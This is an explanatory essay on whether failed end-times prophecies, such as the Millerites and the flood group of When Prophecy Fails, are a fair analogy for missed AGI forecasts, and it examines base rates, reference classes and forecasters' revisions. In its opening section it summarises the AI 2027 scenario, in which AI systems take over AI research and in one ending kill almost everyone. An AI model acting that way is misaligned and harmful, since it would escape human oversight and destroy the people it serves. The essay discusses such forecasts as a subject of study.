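# Failed end-times prophecies as an analogy for missed AGI forecasts

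## The comparison and the argument behind it

Critics of the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near often liken it to religious movements that named a date for the end of the world and were wrong. Two critics drew on this comparison in November 2026, after the AI Futures Project, a small research group that forecasts AI progress, returned its dates for the decisive stage of AI development to 2027 on 10 November. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, grow far more capable than people and, in one of two endings, kill almost everyone in 2030. A day after the update, the writer Alex Wennerberg (2026) began *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* with the sentence "The AI prophets of doom have updated their timelines." Within a week, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), in *The Doom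 Franchise*, described a "millenarian death cult" in the San Francisco Bay Area and called *AI 2027* one of its screeds.

The scenario may prove wrong about its headline date, 2027, but that year has not yet come.

### The terms

A millenarian movement is a group that expects a sudden, total and imminent change of the world, for better or worse. The name comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. A standard example is the following of William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher from New York State who calculated from the Bible that Christ would return in about 1843. His followers eventually settled on 22 October 1844. Scholars also use the term for secular movements. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), an entry in the *Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements* (CDAMM), applies it especially to those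 that draw on religious themes without saying so, and discusses strands of Marxism and Nazism under that heading. Another CDAMM entry, Susannah Crockford's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, covers the belief that technology will bring either a golden age or the destruction of the human race.

A failed prophecy is a dated prediction, held on religious or revealed authority, whose event did not happen. Miller's prediction that Christ would appear on 22 October 1844 is an example. An AGI forecast that rests on trends and arguments outsiders can dispute is not a failed prophecy under this definition, however badly it misses. The definition is narrow because calling AGI forecasters "prophets" would assume that people who miss a forecast behave like people whose prophecy has failed, which needs to be investigated.

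A belief is disconfirmed when something happens that it ruled out or implied was unlikely. The ordinary morning of 23 October 1844 disconfirmed Miller's belief outright. A forecast that gives an event a low probability is disconfirmed less decisively when the event happens, because it didn't rule the event out. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of good predictions, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did so in July 2025.

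AGI is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. For example, a single system could do the desk work of an accountant and of a chemist as well as either of them. Writers set the threshold differently. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom CDAMM quotes, asked for "common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason, and plan" across many domains. The AI Futures Project ties its dates to more precise milestones. The main one is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect this milestone in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They treat the automation of all white-collar work as a separate, later milestone, with a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

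A timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI milestone arrives, usually a probability distribution over years. For example, someone might give AGI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2100. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people use the word for the time until an AI system has some particular ability, until AI has visible effects in the physical world, until humans can no longer change the course of events, and until everyone is dead. Two people who both say "2027" may therefore be forecasting different events.

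The median date is the date by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Until November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%, so his median date was the end of 2028. A median date can be well after the most likely single year. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to arrival before 2027, 18% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 13% to 2029 and the rest to later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her total reaches 50% only in late 2029. The forecasts behind *AI 2027* had this pattern when it was published. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a critic of the scenario, reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that 2027 was the forecasters' "modal (most likely) year" and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

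### The argument in four premises

Critics seldom spell out the steps between "this looks like an end-times movement" and "do not believe it". The fullest version has four premises.

1. Belief that AGI is near resembles the belief of millenarian movements.
2. Millenarian movements double down after a failed date. They hold the belief at least as strongly as before, or promote it harder.
3. People who forecast that AGI is near have missed dates, or will miss them.
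4. They respond to those misses as millenarian movements do.

Therefore their forecasts deserve little trust.

Premises 1 and 2 are meant to make premise 4 plausible. If two groups hold the same kind of belief, and one is known to cling to it after the predicted date passes, a careful observer might expect the other to do the same. A critic who could show directly that AGI forecasters cling to their beliefs after a miss wouldn't need the comparison with Miller or any other preacher. The analogy is useful when nobody has yet seen how the forecasters behave, as with the date in the title of *AI 2027*.

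Premise 3 can mean either that AGI forecasters have missed their dates or that they will miss them. Readers can check the first claim against the record. The second is itself a forecast that AGI will not arrive on time, so a critic who relies on it has assumed that the forecasters are wrong and cannot then offer the argument as a reason to think so.

Another argument often accompanies this one. An essay from the Social Science Research Council sets the fear of superintelligence beside a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which somebody publicly expected an apocalypse. Its argument is that such predictions have always failed, so this one probably will too. That inference relies on the record of past predictions and needs none of the four premises, which concern what believers do after a prediction fails.

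### The claim about behaviour and the claim about truth

"Do not trust them" can rest on either of two claims about the forecasters. The behavioural claim is that they will not openly revise a stated date or probability in the direction the evidence points. The truth claim is that they are wrong, and that AGI will not come when they say. Critics easily move from one claim to the other because both sound like reasons to stop listening, but the behavioural claim does not entail the truth claim.

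A forecaster who decided some years ago that AI systems would take over AI research in 2027, and has ignored all new evidence since, may still be right by luck. The outcome depends on chips, money, algorithms and government decisions, and his stubbornness is not evidence about any of these. Similarly, a forecaster who revises every month and explains each change can still be wrong.

The behavioural claim does bear on how much weight an outsider should give to the forecasters' word, and a little probability theory shows how much. Let T stand for "AGI arrives by the date they name" and S for "they say that it will". A listener who hears S should multiply the odds she gave to T by the ratio

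P(S | T) / P(S | not T),

which measures how much likelier the forecasters are to say it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose she began at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the forecasters follow the evidence well enough to be four times likelier to say S when T is true, her odds rise to 4 to 9, which is about 31%. If they would say S whatever the evidence showed, the ratio is 1 and she stays at 10%. She has no reason to go below 10%. For that the forecasters would have to be likelier to say S when it is false, and stubbornness alone does not make them so.

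If every premise holds, the argument removes whatever confidence the listener had based on the forecasters' authority. That may be most of the confidence of someone who believes in AGI by 2027 mainly because clever people do, but very little of the confidence of someone who has looked at the reasons herself.

Much of the dispute is about how far an outsider can examine the forecasters' reasons. The forecasters said the biggest single reason for their November change was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from the models themselves. Anthropic redacted the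 most important evidence, saying that competitors could use it. Outsiders can't check that evidence and have to decide whom to believe, so the character of the people involved matters more than it does for a published trend.

These writers make different claims. Wennerberg says he will not judge whether the predictions are true. He takes the researchers to be sincere and asks why people who see a real chance of extinction next year write about it in such calm, clinical prose. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, disputes only the accuracy of the forecasts, calling projections of imminent AGI "widely off the mark". Williams also doubts that superintelligence is imminent, and his first reason is the general principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But he thinks the people he affectionately calls crazy are right about the direction of change, and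 that sceptics must allow that they may be right about its speed too. Mowshowitz thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is less likely than not and worries that some people are overreacting, but he considers the AI Futures Project's move towards earlier dates sound.

Recht is the most instructive case because he uses religious vocabulary most freely and reaches a conclusion that doesn't fit neatly with either claim. He argues that scenarios like *AI 2027* distil what engineers and executives want to build, with trillions of dollars behind them. "They are design documents, not forecasts," he writes. On that view, the millenarians may well get some of what they predict, and his readers should worry more about what these people want than about whether their predictions are wrong.

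### What evidence would bear on each premise

For premise 1, a critic needs features that both groups share, and can draw on existing lists. One by the biblical scholar Dale Allison, reproduced by CenSAMM, includes the expectation of an imminent righting of wrongs, a fresh revelation, a charismatic leader, fictive kinship (members treating one another as family) and the interpretation of disappointed expectations. A critic who counts this last feature as a resemblance is including premise 4 in premise 1.

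CDAMM reports the work of Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who finds in some writing about AI the same imminent end and new order of perfected humans as in Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He also finds differences, which are evidence too. The AI version condemns the present world as ignorant and inadequate, where the older texts condemn it as evil, and it puts evolution in the place of God. The similarities don't settle whether a group will double down when a prediction fails, because groups that share a story about the end can differ in everything that determines how their members respond. Calling a group millenarian is weak evidence by itself, since, as CenSAMM notes, political writers have long used millenarian language to discredit rivals as fanatics.

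Historians and sociologists can test premise 2 using records of what members believed and did before and after the predicted date, preferably written at the time. The evidence has to include groups that broke up, which leave fewer papers and fewer descendants than groups that lasted, such as the followers of Miller who founded new churches. *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter about a small group that expected a flood in December 1954, is the work usually cited, so support for the premise depends a good deal on the reliability of that one study.

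Premise 3 depends on the forecast as its author first stated it, including the milestone, the date and the probability, because without all three it can be hard to tell whether the forecast missed. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted, in CDAMM's summary, that greater-than-human intelligence would most likely appear within thirty years, and no later than 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the 2030 limit has not yet passed. A forecast's conditions matter too. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027, that would count against their forecast only to the extent that development had continued at full speed.

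Premise 4 can be tested by comparing what forecasters wrote before and after a disconfirmation, to see whether they changed the date or probability, whether the change went in the direction the evidence pointed, and whether they acknowledged it. Recht makes a general charge that campaigners who argue from exponential curves invite the public to admire what they got right and overlook the rest. A specific forecasting record would be a better test. For instance, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave four reasons for an earlier median date for the Automated Coder, defined as AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders. That revision followed faster progress than the forecasters had expected, whereas critics have in mind cases where progress disappoints.

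The release of GPT-5 looked like such a case. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes a model that many had expected to be a big step towards AGI and that many users found a step backward in daily use. According to the title, the people who warn of AI catastrophe were not discouraged. They were doubling down if their forecasts had made a disappointing GPT-5 unlikely, but the evidence justified holding steady if the forecasts had left ample room for one.

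A critic also needs a comparison group. People are generally slow to give up a stated opinion, so premise 4 counts against forecasters of near AGI only if they are slower than others who turned out to be wrong. The superforecasters who put the chance of the mathematics gold medal at 2.3% are one such group, and their later estimates can be checked in the same way.

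## Who compares AGI belief to end-times movements, and what they infer

Writers who compare the belief that AGI is near to an end-times movement often make quite different points. Some trace where the belief came from, and others compare its story to the Book of Revelation and find the same plot. Only a few conclude from the comparison that readers should doubt the belief, though the histories may give that impression.

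### Ancestry

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Western enthusiasm for technology grew out of a medieval Christian hope that the useful arts could help restore the perfection Adam had lost. He traced that hope through to atomic weapons, space flight, genetic engineering and AI.

Robert Geraci, the scholar of religion whose findings CDAMM reports, narrowed the argument to AI in a 2008 paper, "Apocalyptic AI". He studied popular science, including books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He writes that ancient Jews and Christians expected God to raise the dead in glorified bodies, while these books describe people uploading their minds into machines and enjoying a virtual paradise in perfect virtual bodies. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a student's 2022 essay, quotes the paper at length. It appeared on the Effective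 Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and puts much of its effort into AI risk.

Geraci established a line of descent from end-times belief to AI optimists such as Moravec and Kurzweil, but it doesn't automatically extend to the people who now warn that AI may kill everyone.

Susannah Crockford's entry in CDAMM traces AGI belief to two sources. One is a series of attempts to perfect the human body. In the nineteenth-century Oneida Community in New York State, John Humphrey Noyes matched couples for breeding by their physical and spiritual qualities. Later came the eugenics movement, and then cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, which had about 250 people in storage in the United States by 2014. The other source is ideas from mathematicians. In 1958 Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von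 Neumann, his colleague on the atomic bomb project, spoke of progress accelerating towards "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. I. J. Good then proposed that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The AI Futures Project's forecasts rest on a later version of Good's idea, which does not depend on perfecting the human body.

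Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, would separate the two traditions even further. In *X-Risk* (2020), he argued that human extinction is a modern idea, which people could form only once they stopped assuming that the universe would always contain minds and values. Unlike an apocalypse, which brings history to its proper end with somebody left to judge or save, extinction just stops it. If Moynihan is right, someone who fears extinction by AI has more in common with someone who fears an asteroid than with William Miller.

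### A shared plot

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), the Social Science Research Council essay that relies on Wikipedia's list of failed end dates, also has the most detailed account of the story that AI belief shares with end-times movements. It divides a typical millenarian story into six stages: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when humanity's survival is in doubt, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, people have flawed bodies and limited minds, and the prophecy is that technology will free them. First, people lose their jobs and society goes through upheaval. Then a superintelligence may destroy everyone unless researchers solve the alignment problem, which means getting an AI system's goals to match human values. If they do, abundance and digital immortality follow.

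The stages fit well, partly because Thelot draws on two groups who disagree. Optimists promise liberation from the body, while it is mainly pessimists who warn of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known pessimist, doesn't expect the rescue to succeed under anything like present conditions.

Thelot's example of a secular rescue, in which scientists work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid, raises a bigger problem. If astronomers really did find an asteroid on a collision course, they would announce it, people would panic, humanity's survival would be in doubt, and a successful deflection would come as a deliverance. The astronomers would be right even though events followed most of the stages.

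In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025), a security scholar at Georgia Tech, applies the theological word *katechon*, meaning whatever holds back the end of the world, to Yudkowsky's proposal of an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. The investor Peter Thiel reverses these roles. He warns that fear of AI and climate change will bring a global tyranny, which he calls the Antichrist, and he has named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as candidates for that role. So people within the AI world use religious vocabulary too, not only outside critics.

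Lindsay also gives the boldest estimate of any of these critics. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero", where AGI means one system that exceeds people in all cognitive areas, a higher bar than matching them in most. He bases this estimate on his view that AGI forecasters misunderstand intelligence, not on the religious parallels. He cites the philosopher John Haugeland's 1979 remark that "computers don't give a damn", meaning that they have no stake in the world they describe. Whether a machine needs such a stake to do the work is open to question, since Lindsay grants that machines already beat people at chess and Go. But that is a question about minds, and answering it doesn't require the comparison to end-times movements.

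Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an essay for MIT Technology Review, makes a similar comparison between belief in AGI and conspiracy thinking. He writes that a machine smarter than people that can do everything "is not a technology" but "a dream, unmoored from reality", and that once you see this, other parallels with conspiracy thinking start to leap out. The parallels therefore depend on first accepting that AGI is a dream. A reader who hasn't accepted this has no particular reason to find them damning, and using them to support it would be circular.

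Two pieces from autumn 2026 look instead at who benefits from the story. Both followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, who said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, backed him and put the risk of human extinction within ten years above 10%. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that almost nobody in the press asked where such claims come from. He thinks the industry has sold the public a myth of super-smart men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and that critics should respond by addressing "the framing" rather than the probabilities. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls Hubinger's estimate a "prophecy" and says the companies would be "neither the first weapons manufacturers nor the first cult leaders" to profit from predicting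 doom.

This is a good reason to discount a chief executive who says his product may be powerful enough to end the world. It is a weaker reason to discount an employee who resigns over that risk, and The Contrarian's writer concedes that there are plenty of true believers. Ball prefers to argue about the framing, but that does not explain why the 10% figure would be wrong.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* treats the religious comparison as only partly right. It places the fear of AI at the end of a modern series that includes nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and finds no such fears during the Industrial Revolution. In the 1860s British intellectuals worried that industrial civilisation would collapse when coal ran out, but the public took no notice. Popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation began straight after the First World War. The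 closest earlier match is millenarian movements, whose effects on believers look "remarkably similar", but those movements expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, while the modern fears are of destruction. The article tries to explain why such fears spread, and says that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately.

### From resemblance to distrust

Thelot concludes that because the AI apocalypse is no different from earlier ones, the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". Two writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose community takes the warnings seriously, have argued for something similar at greater length.

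*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post from late 2025, is written as a letter to open after the collapse of what the poster took to be a financial bubble in AI. The poster feared that some people would, like Kurzweil, find a sense in which they had been right all along. Others would postpone the date, like Elon Musk, who by the poster's count had promised self-driving Teslas within about a year some seven times. The poster calls postponing the date "kicking the can down the road" and says it had already begun with *AI 2027* and the forecasters on the website Metaculus.

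The poster is more careful about this than the phrase suggests. There is "nothing inherently wrong" with moving a date, the post continues, and no easy way to tell when a reasonable adjustment turns into the same mistake made again. The advice is to treat repeated moves as a reason to rethink from the beginning, which might lead a person straight back to the same view. (The AI Futures Project's dates have since moved earlier, which the image of a can kicked down the road doesn't cover.)

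The poster is then less careful and asks, "What's the base rate of millennialist views being correct? 0.00%?" A footnote in the same post undercuts this. The Metaculus date for AGI had slipped from 2030 to 2033 in one year, so the poster jokes that by 2033 it will have slipped to 2057, and adds that anyone who finds this sort of induction ridiculous is right. The base-rate question relies on much the same reasoning, which extrapolates from past misses without examining the forecast itself.

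The student paper *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* offers a more usable argument. Because predictions of the end have a terrible record, anyone who makes a new one should show how it clearly differs from the old ones and why that difference makes it credible. Evangelical predictions fail this test because they rest on scripture, which has no record of accurate forecasts. Climate science passes because all 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000 projected warming, and ten matched the rate that followed.

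The student thinks AI researchers fail the test because they have promised too much since the 1950s. James Lighthill's 1973 report to the British government described "a pronounced feeling of disappointment" among them. Japan spent $850 million on its Fifth Generation Project, a much-publicised AI programme that launched in 1981 and ended in 1992 with little to show for it. The student concludes that the philosopher Toby Ord had no good grounds for giving unaligned AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century and climate change only 0.1%. The student is 95% confident that the religious parallel exists and makes AI warnings less credible, but is unsure by how much.

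The failures in the student's account are unfulfilled promises, such as machines that were meant to be intelligent but weren't. Nobody at the Fifth Generation Project was predicting the end of the world. These failures are evidence against claims that AGI is near, but they are weak evidence about what AGI would do if it came.

### What 200 failed dates can establish

Taken at face value, the base-rate argument is simple arithmetic. A standard way of turning a run of failures like the one on Thelot's list into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession: if something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, give it a chance of

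(s + 1) / (n + 2)

next time. The rule assumes that the trials are alike and that the observer began with no idea of the rate. With no successes in 200 trials it gives 1/202, or about 0.5%.

That is a low number, but 0.5% of eight billion people is 40 million, and it would be strange for policy to ignore that. The figure is also sensitive to how the trials are counted. Most entries on the list come from Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and many are readings of the same few texts, so the 200 dates amount to far fewer than 200 independent trials. If they represent ten independent ways of reasoning about the end, the rule gives 1/12, about 8%.

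A bigger difficulty is choosing what statisticians call a reference class, the group of past predictions to which the AGI forecast belongs. The critics' own writings and the comments beneath them contain several candidates.

| What the AGI forecast might be an instance of | Record of that group | Why the match is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Public predictions of the end of the world | Over 200 on Thelot's list, no hits | Most rest on scripture |
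| Fears that industrial technology will end civilisation | No hits in Palladium's series | Some dangers, such as nuclear war, remain |
| Promises by AI researchers | Two large disappointments in the student's essay | The essay leaves out the successes |
| Forecasts of scores on AI tests | Progress was faster than forecasters expected, a commenter on the student's essay notes | A test score is not AGI |
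| Projections from climate models | 17 of 17 right on direction, ten on rate | AI has no theory as well tested as the greenhouse effect |

A critic who picks the first row and a forecaster who picks the fourth can each call the result a base rate. Their arithmetic is correct, but neither has shown that their row is the right one.

Some predictions also fail because people believed them. Crockford's entry in CDAMM includes the "Y2K bug", the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would break down on 1 January 2000. Very few problems occurred, but programmers had spent years repairing the software, so the lack of problems doesn't show that the warning was foolish. Palladium's writer makes a related point about the 1920s and 1930s, when fear of another industrial war helped to produce the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships. Some of those who feared that war correctly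 predicted that cities would be bombed but overestimated the effects and wrongly expected civilisation to end, so their forecasts are hard to count as simply right or wrong.

None of this entitles forecasters to ignore the record and pick the reference class that suits them. The student's test is reasonable, and forecasters can try to meet it by pointing to the evidence that sets their prediction apart. A base rate is a starting point. Suppose one reader starts at 0.5%, based on Thelot's list, and another at 10%, and both see evidence that is 20 times likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't. The first reader ends at about 9% and the second at about 69%. With evidence a thousand times likelier, they would end at 83% and 99%. So the choice of reference class matters a great deal when the evidence is thin and much less when it is strong, and people who argue over reference classes are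 often really disagreeing about the evidence.

The list of two hundred failed doomsdays also bears on only half of what the forecasters claim. It counts against the prediction that AI systems will kill us, but not against the prediction that they will match people at most cognitive work by 2030, which is about a technology and not the end of the world. Even against the first prediction the evidence is limited, because if a prophecy of human extinction had come true, no one would have been left to record it.

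### Nobody is left to record a hit

The student concedes this on the first page: no one can look back on a history in which humanity died out. Let *r* be the share of extinction predictions that come true. Then, for every value of *r* below 1,

P(the list shows only failures | somebody is alive to read it) = 1.

If a prediction of extinction came true, no one would be left to read about it. Readers will therefore see only failed predictions whether *r*, the chance that such a prediction comes true, is one in a million or one in three, and they can't use the unbroken run of failures to work out which value is correct.

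This point applies only to predictions that would have left no witnesses if they had come true, though readers sometimes take it to dispose of the base-rate argument altogether. Even there, it doesn't turn a failed prediction into a success. Most of the predictions on the list would have left witnesses. The earliest entry Thelot discusses is Simon bar Giora, a first-century Jewish rebel leader whose victories made some people hope for the Messianic Age, when nations would beat their swords into ploughshares. People would have noticed its arrival, just as Miller's followers would have noticed the return of Christ. Failed predictions of utopia, including modern ones, therefore count fully against the methods behind them. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, foresees "an era of radical abundance" once AGI arrives, and if that era fails to appear, people will be around to notice.

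Some people would live through a disaster that killed half of humanity and could report it, and people could also observe the events leading up to extinction. In *AI 2027*, AI systems take over AI research three years before anyone dies as a result, which leaves ample time to check that part of the forecast.

Survival may carry some information even about the risk of extinction itself. In *Universes* (1989), the philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner facing fifty marksmen who all miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed his own death, but he should still wonder whether they missed on purpose. Philosophers still disagree about how far this reasoning applies to the human race. At most, a long survival suggests that the dangers humanity has been living with are small. Ord uses the survival record this way for natural risks, and the student describes him using the fossil record to estimate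 how often supervolcanic eruptions large enough to cause mass extinction occur. No such record exists for a technology that nobody has built yet.

### Descent and truth

A well-known weakness of the argument from ancestry is that a belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. In CDAMM, Crockford presents gene editing as a possible successor to eugenics, a movement whose American laws led to the sterilisation of 60,000 to 70,000 people. In 2016, doctors in China used the gene-editing technique CRISPR in treating a patient with lung cancer. Any link to eugenics had no bearing on whether the treatment helped him, which depended on his cells.

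A critic can make a stronger argument from the belief's ancestry by claiming that its religious origins fully explain why people hold it, whether or not it is true. The belief would then carry no weight, because forecasters would hold it whatever the evidence showed. The student makes this kind of argument, claiming that AI researchers' predictions keep going wrong because of inherited religious stories. But the student admits that people in every field exaggerate their own importance, and so has to add that AI researchers are unusual in predicting apocalypse.

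If this explanation is right, people influenced by a story about an imminent end should err in one direction, by expecting too much too soon. Commenters on the essay cited cases where AI advanced faster than expected: the defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the language model GPT-3, and a forecasting exercise in which scores on AI tests rose well ahead of the predictions. The student hadn't known about the recent cases and conceded that they made AI risk somewhat more credible. The superforecasters who all but ruled out a gold medal in mathematics also expected too little. AI forecasters have erred in both directions, which is hard to attribute to the influence of the Book of Revelation.

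### The answer to "rapture of the nerds"

For decades, critics have called worry about AI religious, usually with the phrase "the rapture of the nerds". Lindsay's version is "Nerds will be raptured". The usual defence is that the causes are natural, the outcome is uncertain and nobody is promising salvation.

One commenter persuaded of the danger told the student that AI risk is "a prediction based on good theory and careful experiments". He compared it to Einstein's 1916 prediction of gravitational waves, which physicists confirmed about a century later, and to the greenhouse effect, which scientists proposed in 1824, long before anyone measured the warming. Borrowing from Geraci, the student answers that the line between science and religion is "neither clearly nor permanently demarcated", and that claims about the singularity cannot be falsified anyway. But the student also says that AI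 predictions have a long history of turning out false. A prediction can't be both unfalsifiable and false, so the two complaints must apply to different predictions. The first applies to the claim that superintelligence will come one day, but not to a forecast that gives a milestone and a year, which can be shown to be wrong. The comparison with Einstein is too strong, though, because he had equations that described what a gravitational wave would look like, and nobody has equations for AGI.

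The claim of uncertainty is easier to check, because the forecasters publish numbers. Hubinger's "greater than 10%" leaves room for survival to be much more likely than not, and Miller did not talk about October 1844 that way. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* used similar reasoning to defend the movement's work. The poster had cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought current approaches were unlikely to lead to AGI. The commenter answered that many of those experts could still see a chance of 10% or more, which would be enough to justify the effort. The commenter also wished people would go back to stressing their uncertainty as they had before ChatGPT, thereby admitting that some had stopped. The poster would reply that the numbers come from "fake graphs and gut intuition", and Lindsay speaks of an "illusion of precision". They may be right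 about how a given number was produced, but someone who believes in a made-up 10% chance is still committed to much less than someone who is certain.

Whether AGI belief offers salvation depends on the believer. Yudkowsky's does not, since he expects that if anyone builds a superhuman AI under present conditions "literally everyone on Earth will die", believers included. Hassabis's plainly does. *AI 2027* falls in between, since its second ending has AI that is "unimaginably amazing in almost every way". Thelot replies that the pessimists still have saviours, the few technologists who might solve alignment, and asks who would get into the resulting paradise. Another of the student's commenters, who admired the essay, thought the choice between salvation and destruction attracts people who have left strict religious homes and miss having a shared meaning, because it offers "relief from uncertainty".

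That may well describe some of the people involved. One test would be whether those from strict religious homes give earlier dates for AGI than their colleagues and are slower to change them.

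## "When Prophecy Fails": what it claimed and what its archive shows

Premise 2, that millenarian movements double down after a failed date, owes much of its fame to *When Prophecy Fails*. Festinger, Riecken and Schachter wrote the book after posing as believers to join the group that expected the flood, about thirty people who met in two Midwestern homes. For almost seventy years, most readers knew the group only through the book. Thomas Kelly (2025) then compared the book with the researchers' own notes in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* and concluded that every major claim in the book is false.

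### The flood that did not come

Dorothy Martin, whom the book calls Marian Keech, was a housewife in the Chicago suburb of Oak Park. She believed that beings from other planets, including one who claimed to be Jesus Christ, sent her messages by moving her hand across the page, a practice known as automatic writing. In 1954 she met Charles and Lillian Laughead, former missionaries who ran a discussion group on flying saucers and the occult in East Lansing, Michigan. Charles was a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre.

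The messages eventually predicted that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would collect the believers the day before. Charles sent the warning to editors and publishers in August and September, and a Chicago newspaper ran a story about Martin. Festinger, Riecken and Schachter, then at the University of Minnesota, were already studying how believers respond to failed prophecies. They read the story, joined the group and paid several other people to join.

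By December some followers had left their jobs or studies or given away possessions. The university dismissed Charles for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively. Newspapers mocked the group, which refused most interviews.

The group had already waited in vain for saucers several times before the predicted flood failed to come. On 17 December a caller who gave his name as "Captain Video" told Martin that one would land in her back garden at four that afternoon. The researchers took him for a practical joker. Her followers removed all the metal from their clothes, waited until about half past five and then agreed that it had been a practice session. Martin received another message promising a landing that night, and they waited until half past three in the morning.

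On the evening of 20 December they expected a visitor at midnight who would lead them to a saucer. They had rehearsed a password ("I left my hat at home") and carried stamped envelopes as passports. When one clock showed 12:05, somebody noticed another that showed 11:55, and they agreed that it was not yet midnight. The second clock struck twelve and nobody came, and by four in the morning Martin was crying.

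At a quarter to five Martin wrote out what became known as the Christmas message, according to which the little group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. She suggested telling the press, and people who had turned reporters away for days began ringing the newspapers. They announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve and hope that a saucer would still pick them up. About 200 rowdy spectators turned up, but no saucer came. Two days later the authorities issued a warrant for Martin and Charles Laughead. Martin fled the area under threat of committal to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads had to fight accusations of insanity to keep their children.

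Festinger and his colleagues acknowledged that the group scattered, but blamed these legal troubles. They wrote that Martin and the Laugheads came through with their faith "firm, unshaken and lasting".

### Five conditions and a mechanism

The three psychologists had a hypothesis before they met Martin. From the history of movements such as the Millerites, they thought that a failed prophecy could make believers proselytise harder, meaning that they try harder to win converts. They expected this only under five conditions:

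1. The believer holds the belief with deep conviction, and it affects how he behaves.
2. He has committed himself by taking important action that is hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough, and enough about the real world, for events to refute it clearly.
4. Events do refute it, and he recognises that they have.
5. He has the support of other believers.

The first two conditions make the belief hard to drop. The third and fourth put pressure on the believer to drop it, and the fifth helps him resist that pressure.

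Festinger set out the underlying theory more fully a year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people are said to reduce by changing one of them or adding others. Charles Laughead's case shows how the theory is meant to work. He had believed that a flood would come on 21 December, and he could see that it hadn't. Giving up the belief would have removed that conflict but created another, because he would have had to accept that he had thrown away his job for nothing. It was easiest to add a new belief that let him keep the old one. The Christmas message supplied it by explaining that the prophecy had been true and the group's goodness had changed the outcome. A lone believer might find that explanation thin, but it seems sounder if the people around him accept it, and each new convert gives him another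 reason to think it correct.

The hypothesis therefore predicts that believers who meet all five conditions will recruit more after the date than before it, while people who had risked little or who waited alone will drift away. If the group had been recruiting energetically all along, the calls to the newspapers on 21 December would be much weaker evidence for the hypothesis.

### The researchers' notes

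Festinger's papers are in the Bentley Historical Library at the University of Michigan. Box 4, which the library unsealed recently, holds transcripts, telephone logs, Martin's messages and the notes the researchers and their paid observers made at the time. Kelly also used another university archive in Michigan, a collection of UFO papers in West Virginia and the flying-saucer magazines of the 1950s. He has posted redacted copies of the archival sources online, so other scholars can check his reading.

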